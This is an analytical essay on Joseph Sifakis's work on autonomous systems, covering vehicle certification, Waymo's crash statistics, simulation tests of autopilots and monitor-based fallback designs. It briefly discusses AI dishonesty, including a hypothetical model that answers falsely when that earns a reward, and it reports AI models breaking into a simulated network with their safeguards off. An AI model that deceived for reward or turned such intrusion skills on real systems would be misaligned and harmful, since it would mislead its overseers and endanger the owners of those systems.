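In the United States, manufacturers have certified their own vehicles since the 1960s. They declare that a model meets the federal safety standards and sell it without prior approval. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can investigate afterwards and order a recall. It also requires reports of crashes involving automated driving. The federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights, and none of them tests whether software drives well. States can add their own conditions, such as the permits California requires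 for driverless cars.

Sifakis's comparison of automated vehicles with toasters is the wrong way round in the European Union. There, a national authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it, a process called type approval. Since 2022 the rules have covered fully automated vehicles, at first only in small series. For toasters, European law accepts the maker's own declaration.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, known as WP.29, accommodates both systems. Under its 1958 agreement, countries recognise one another's type approvals. Its 1998 agreement covers only technical requirements, so the United States can take part and keep self-certification. One regulation under the older agreement covers automated lane keeping. Another requires makers to show that they manage updates properly and to go back to the authority if an update affects something it has approved.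 Rules for automated driving in general were on the forum's agenda for June 2026. They require the maker to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe.

Sifakis's warning therefore applies mainly to the United States, which also provides most of the evidence about driverless cars. He is wrong to list medical devices as self-certified without qualification, because American and European rules both require outside review of the riskiest ones.

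### What a hundred million miles can prove

SciLogs quotes Sifakis's caricature of a manufacturer: "I've driven a hundred million miles without accident." Taken literally, this would be impressive, because human drivers would have had hundreds of accidents over that distance. The claim is much weaker evidence if it means only that nobody died.

The calculation is the one that gave the testing times for aircraft, with miles in place of hours: after M miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/M. After 100 million such miles, the true rate could therefore be as high as 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 1.09. Average human drivers would also have a 34% chance of covering that distance without a death. To show that a car is at least as safe as they are, its maker needs

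3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. If one person dies along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million. These sums assume that the software, the roads and the weather stay much the same throughout, so that every mile tests the same thing.

When Sifakis spoke, this was a strong argument against relying on mileage. Waymo's cars have since driven almost exactly the distance in the calculation.

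### Waymo's record

Waymo reports about 271 million miles with no one at the wheel up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas and period, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault (Waymo, 2026). It gives each result as a percentage and a number of crashes avoided, from which one can calculate approximate totals. The injury figures come from a company statement in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

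| Type of crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Even for the most serious crashes, where Waymo had only about three, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 13% of the human rate. The earlier figures, up to March, included a 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Quartz (2026). The cars hit and injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, although nobody has proved that the cars recognise them. The evidence on this point is very good, though Sifakis would rank it as merely empirical.

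Most of it comes from the company, which chose the method and has an obvious interest in the result. Quartz reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with Swiss Re, a reinsurer. A more independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on autonomous cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but Waymo's rate would have to be more than three times the measured one to match the human rate.

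These results also count against the rule Sifakis ended his lecture with. He described the European precautionary principle as refusing to use anything, whatever its benefits, if nobody can precisely assess its possible harm. Applying the principle that strictly in the five American cities would have meant about 840 more crashes with injuries.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and at RAND's rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the whole distance. Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stationary vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Counting one death, regardless of fault, gives an upper bound of 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, the bound would be 1.10, practically the same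 as the human rate. A crash like this is no evidence of how well the software drives, so a useful estimate for deaths will need judgements about fault as well as more miles. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes it likely that the cars also kill fewer people, because many of the same crashes cause both, but it does not rule out a rare kind of failure that is usually fatal.

No one can assume the same results in a new city either. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June. At the average human rate for the five cities, that distance would produce about 33 crashes with injuries, enough for a rough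 comparison. At RAND's rate, it would produce only a tenth of a death, too few to compare death rates. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so their record doesn't show how they would perform on unmapped country roads.

Updates pose the same problem over time. Between March and June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every month, as Sifakis says Tesla does, and wanted new evidence for each version. At its present rate, it would expect about 12 crashes with injuries a month, and a new version that doubled that number would probably be noticeable. But a version that killed people ten times as often as human drivers do would still have a 16% chance of causing no deaths that month.

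## Sifakis's later work on autonomy, November 2018 to 2026

In *Autonomous Systems* (November 2018), Sifakis divided the work of an autonomous agent into five functions. He kept the three abilities from his earlier paper that year (choosing goals, planning and adapting) and added two for understanding the surroundings. Such a division can help engineers find which part of a car's driving went wrong, whereas a crash rate measures only how well the car drives as a whole.

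### Five functions

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist.

- Perception turns the sensor data into a cyclist 30 metres ahead, moving at 15 km/h.
- Reflection adds the cyclist to a model of the surroundings, which also contains the lanes, the oncoming traffic and what each road user might do next.
- Goal management chooses goals that are compatible at that moment, such as overtaking and avoiding a collision.
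- Planning works out the manoeuvre.
- Self-adaptation changes the goals or the model when conditions change, for instance when the road turns out to be icy.

A thermostat needs none of the five functions. Its input is a number that needs no interpretation, and it only switches between on and off. A chess robot mainly needs goals and plans, because it can see the whole board and the rules never change. A driverless car needs all five. Sifakis compares systems by whether a machine or a person performs each function. This is more cautious than multiplying three factors, because it gives only a partial ranking, and only of agents with the same goals.

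He treats planning as a game against the surroundings. The car controls some of the moves and other road users make the rest. A good plan has a response to everything they might do, keeps the car out of bad states and lets it reach its target. An algorithm can compute every such plan for a small model, but not for a street. If the car has five options every half second and the traffic can respond to each in ten ways, looking three seconds ahead means considering 50⁶, or about 16 billion, sequences of moves. Real planners therefore look only a short way ahead and rely on ready-made patterns.

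Sifakis concluded that machine learning could meet "only a small portion" of the needs of autonomous systems. He expected it to help mainly with interpreting sensor data and coping with uncertainty. This forecast has proved poor. Developers have since built autopilots in which learned networks do everything from perception to steering, and agents based on language models set their own subgoals and plan their work. But it may not be possible to show that a machine reliably performs a function it has learned, and Sifakis's later papers are mostly about that problem.

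### From proof to simulation

In *Autonomics* (2020), Harel, Marron and Sifakis called on researchers and industry to create a public engineering foundation for autonomous systems. The paper's subtitle is nearly the same as the title of the talk Sifakis had apparently given at ATVA. They named three problems: specifying behaviour for situations nobody foresaw, analysing it in surroundings that include people, and combining conventional software models with machine learning. These problems arise even with a parking robot, whose makers would have to say whether the robot will notice a child left in the car or a dog underneath, and what it will do then.

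In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023), Sifakis and Harel rejected the two usual ways to build an autonomous system. They argued that traditional model-based engineering cannot cope with the complexity, and that nobody can rigorously validate a single learned network that does everything. They recommended a hybrid in which neural networks interpret the scene and model-based software makes the decisions. Sifakis had already preferred this division in 2019. The 2023 paper added a way to check it, called "relative verification", in which engineers prove the conventional software correct on the assumption that the learned components are correct.

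Such a proof is only as reliable as its assumption. Suppose engineers prove that a car never hits anyone its detector reports. If the car meets ten people an hour whom it would hit without detecting them, and the detector misses one person in 10,000, the car will still hit someone about once every 1,000 hours. For the car to match the aircraft rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the detector could miss only one person in ten billion. Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that someone would first have to define what it means for a learned component to be correct, presumably as a probability.

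For hazards that are hard to predict, they turn to assurance in operation. A trusted monitor checks the output of an untrusted system, such as a neural network. If the output violates an essential property, the monitor hands control to a simpler trusted system, which provides a minimal service until the untrusted system recovers. This approach is narrower than the adaptive control of the earlier 2018 paper, in which a controller managed the goals and resources of the whole system. But engineers have less to verify, because they can treat the untrusted system as a black box.

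Parts that are each safe on their own can still fail when combined. If four cars arrive at a four-way stop at the same time and each strictly obeys the right-of-way rule, they may wait for one another forever. Sifakis and Harel conclude that formal verification of a whole autonomous system is not feasible. The number of vehicles keeps changing, and some verification problems are undecidable for systems with an arbitrary number of parts, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in every case. This leaves simulation and testing, in which one program steers simulated traffic into revealing situations while another checks every run against rules in temporal logic.

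This is a considerable retreat from the earlier 2018 paper, in which designers' proofs and what the system learned in operation were together supposed to justify calling the system correct. In 2023, models still matter for designing the decision software, the backup system and the tests, but they no longer support a proof about the whole system. Sifakis and Harel doubt that autonomous systems will reach the aircraft rate, and suggest sharing the work with people instead of aiming for total autonomy.

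They also reject simulated mileage as proof of safety, because some miles are much more informative than others. Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of the code their tests have run, but nobody has an equivalent measure for traffic situations.

One of the paper's pessimistic arguments was soon out of date. Sifakis and Harel submitted the paper in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, and cited "poor progress" in natural language analysis as a sign of how hard it would be to match human understanding. By 2026 Sifakis was writing that machines process text with near-human proficiency. But he had become more pessimistic about verifying neural networks. The 2023 paper mentions promising steps towards verifying them formally, but in 2026 he again wrote that only testing can validate their properties, a claim that the results of the verification competitions contradict.

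### Tests of four open autopilots

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues calculated which tests to run. They tested two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and the autopilots built into two simulators, Carla and LGSVL. All four had to merge onto a main road, change lanes, cross a main road at a yield sign and cross at traffic lights. In each situation a car approaches cautiously and then either waits or goes, and the researchers concentrated on the boundary between the two.

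They located the boundary from the braking and acceleration of each car. A car that wants to merge can still wait if its braking distance is no longer than the distance to the merging point. It can safely go if the next car on the main road is at least

x = v·t + B(v)

away, where v is the speed limit on the main road, t is the time the merging car needs to reach the merging point, and B(v) is the braking distance at speed v. The arriving car may cover v·t in the meantime and must then still have room to stop. The merging car also needs enough free road beyond the merging point to brake behind a stationary vehicle.

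For example, Apollo needs 6.1 metres to stop from 5 m/s, so its test at that speed begins that distance from the merging point. Apollo takes about 1.1 seconds to reach the point. In that time, an arriving car at 80 km/h covers about 25 metres, and it needs another 59.5 to stop, so the critical distance is 84 metres. The researchers varied the positions of the other vehicles between 0 and 320 metres, using smaller steps where the autopilot switched from waiting to going. Since the car could always have waited, a crash meant an autopilot had made a mistake.

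They ran 14,506 tests and found defects in 3,962 of them, or 27%. Adding up their counts for the four situations gives these totals:

| Autopilot | Tests | With a defect | With a crash | A characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4,654 | 1,419 (30%) | 23 (0.5%) | The software failed in 667 lane-change tests |
| Autoware | 2,269 | 515 (23%) | 184 (8%) | The arriving car hit the merging car 164 times |
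| Carla | 3,294 | 743 (23%) | 395 (12%) | 209 crashes while changing lanes |
| LGSVL | 4,289 | 1,285 (30%) | 803 (19%) | It stopped inside the junction in all 53 traffic-light tests |

Most of the defects other than crashes were traffic violations, such as entering a junction while another car was still in it. The researchers deliberately chose situations where failure was likely, so the percentages are not failure rates for the road. An autopilot could also avoid defects by not attempting a manoeuvre. Autoware, for example, had no defects in its 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes.

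The method assumes that an autopilot is rational, meaning that if it passes a hard test, it will also pass an easier version of it. If so, testers need only the hardest cases. But Apollo violated this assumption. At 15 m/s it usually merged when the arriving car was 65 to 80 metres away, waited when that car was 90 to 150 metres away, and merged again at greater distances. This was partly due to the behaviour of the arriving car, which an autopilot also drove. When that car was close, it stopped and let Apollo in, but from further away it had time to steer past within its lane.

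Sifakis later cited this study as evidence that AI driving systems are not rational, but it does not show that AI was to blame. The simulator gave the autopilots the location of every object, so the tests bypassed perception, the function he assigns to neural networks. The faults were in the software that decides and acts. Li and colleagues mention "sloppy design" as a possible cause. The results also complicate the case for hybrids, because they show that separating decision-making from learned perception does not ensure sound decisions. Li and colleagues nevertheless recommend traditional design techniques for decision-making, provided that engineers apply them more rigorously.

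The study is weak evidence about commercial vehicles. Li and colleagues acknowledge the objection that companies build their autopilots with more care, but they think other autopilots very probably share the weakness. Two of the four autopilots they tested belong to simulators and never had to carry passengers. Waymo's record is much better evidence about Waymo's cars, and it rules out frequent failures of this kind in everyday merging, but not a fault that appears only at a particular combination of speeds and distances. Such a fault may be very rare for one car and still occur regularly in a large fleet, so the method could be useful to commercial developers even though the study's percentages don't apply to their cars.

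Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, applied the method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. They found safety problems in all four, including crashes, traffic violations and departures from the road. End-to-end autopilots must also interpret sensor data, so these results are not directly comparable with those for the earlier four. The researchers also ran the autopilots on the Carla Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, and found that it cannot distinguish avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

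### What an agent does and how it decides

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), Sifakis regrouped the five functions around a knowledge base, which stores the agent's goals and abilities, the norms it must obey and the values it uses to weigh its options. One module handles perception, one reacts to the outside world and one manages the agent's own needs, for instance by arranging a recharge when the battery runs low. Sifakis sees a general trend from end-to-end designs to modular ones like this. In January 2025, he and his co-authors had described interest as moving the other way, toward end-to-end designs.

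The paper's main addition to his account of trust is a distinction between behavioural and cognitive properties. Behavioural properties, such as safety and security, concern only an agent's inputs and outputs, so testers can examine them from outside. Cognitive properties concern how it decides. An agent that asserts that the Earth is flat may be lying or may not know any better, and the sentence is the same in both cases. Sifakis defines dishonesty as

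says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

which means that agent x asserts p while knowing that p is false. Similarly, an agent acts irresponsibly if it does something while knowing that its norms forbid it. To check either property, somebody has to find out what the agent knows. His architecture would allow this because people could read the knowledge base, but he thinks current AI systems do not.

He therefore considers most work on "responsible" and "aligned" AI misguided, because researchers draw conclusions about responsibility or ethics from tests of behaviour. He calls the official guidelines "wishful thinking", since they require fairness and accountability without explaining how to build them. He also thinks people mistake ordinary safety failures for ethical ones. When a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a truck and the driver died, the car had not made an ethical choice. In his view, a machine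 cannot be responsible as a person is, because no punishment can make it suffer.

The distinction is sound, but Sifakis draws too strong a conclusion from it. People cannot read one another's minds either, yet courts infer what a defendant knew from what he said and did in different circumstances. Researchers can do something similar with AI. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when nothing depends on the answer, but incorrectly when that would earn it a reward. Neither answer alone would show what the model knew, as Sifakis would expect, but the comparison is evidence that it knew the correct one. Such evidence is never conclusive, and researchers have to think of the right comparison first.

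Even if an agent's knowledge base were readable, somebody would still have to show that the stored knowledge determines what the agent does. The agent could store the fact that p is false and never consult it before speaking.

Sifakis concludes that where trust is essential, nobody should deploy a system without verifying the cognitive properties that trust requires. This is far stricter than his automation frontier, in which he weighed a system's trustworthiness against the harm it could do. By his account, no current driving system could meet this requirement, whatever its record. Yet passengers and pedestrians most need a driverless car not to hit anyone, and Waymo's crash figures are direct evidence about that. His demand is more persuasive for an agent with wide discretion, because its owner cannot foresee all its tasks and test its behaviour on each.

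### How reliable are current agents?

For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis wants a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he says is impossible with current AI components. He does not explain the figure. It is ten times the rate he gives for aircraft, but about a thirtieth of the rate of deaths in human driving. Confirming it by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure. At 30 miles per hour, that is 9 billion miles, or more than 40 years of driving for Waymo's fleet at its spring 2026 pace.

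He judges that today's agents offer only "low-reliability services", mainly in the digital world, such as reserving a restaurant table. As part of his evidence, he says that language models translate fewer than 90% of questions correctly into database queries. At 90%, if errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the probability that ten queries in a row all succeed is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the agent corrected nine errors out of ten, the probability would be 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. He also cites the research firms Gartner and Forrester on companies that cancel agent projects or hesitate to put them into full use, but Gartner's reasons include cost and unclear business value as well as risk.

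By late 2026 agents could do much harder digital work than this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The conditions favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network, their safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access. Even so, the task required original security research, and consistent success at it is hard to describe as low reliability.

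Sifakis also rejects the idea that reasoning will emerge from larger models and more data, calling it a "technically unfounded gamble" and citing only a personal communication. Philipp's software counts against Sifakis's belief that AI systems based on machine learning have very limited reasoning abilities, because the agents had to write code that a prover would accept. It does not show that scale alone produces reasoning, since developers have also changed their training methods. But systems Sifakis would classify as empirical now help to produce mathematical proofs, the kind of knowledge he ranks highest.

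His doubts about consistency have better support. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that the five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. Consistency is part of what Sifakis calls rationality, which includes giving similar solutions to logically equivalent problems. The scores come from one set of questions and don't measure error rates in everyday work, but they show that a model can score high on one attempt and still be unreliable. Such lapses are tolerable when a proof checker or a set of software tests catches them and the agent can try again, but a car at a crossing often can't try again.

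In the physical world, Waymo's cars are the clearest exception to his judgement, although they drive only in cities the company has mapped. Sifakis points to the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo cars blocked roads. He attributes the jam to each car correctly following its own programming, much like the four cars at the stop signs in his 2023 example. Crash statistics do not include such failures, even if the stationary cars delay an ambulance.
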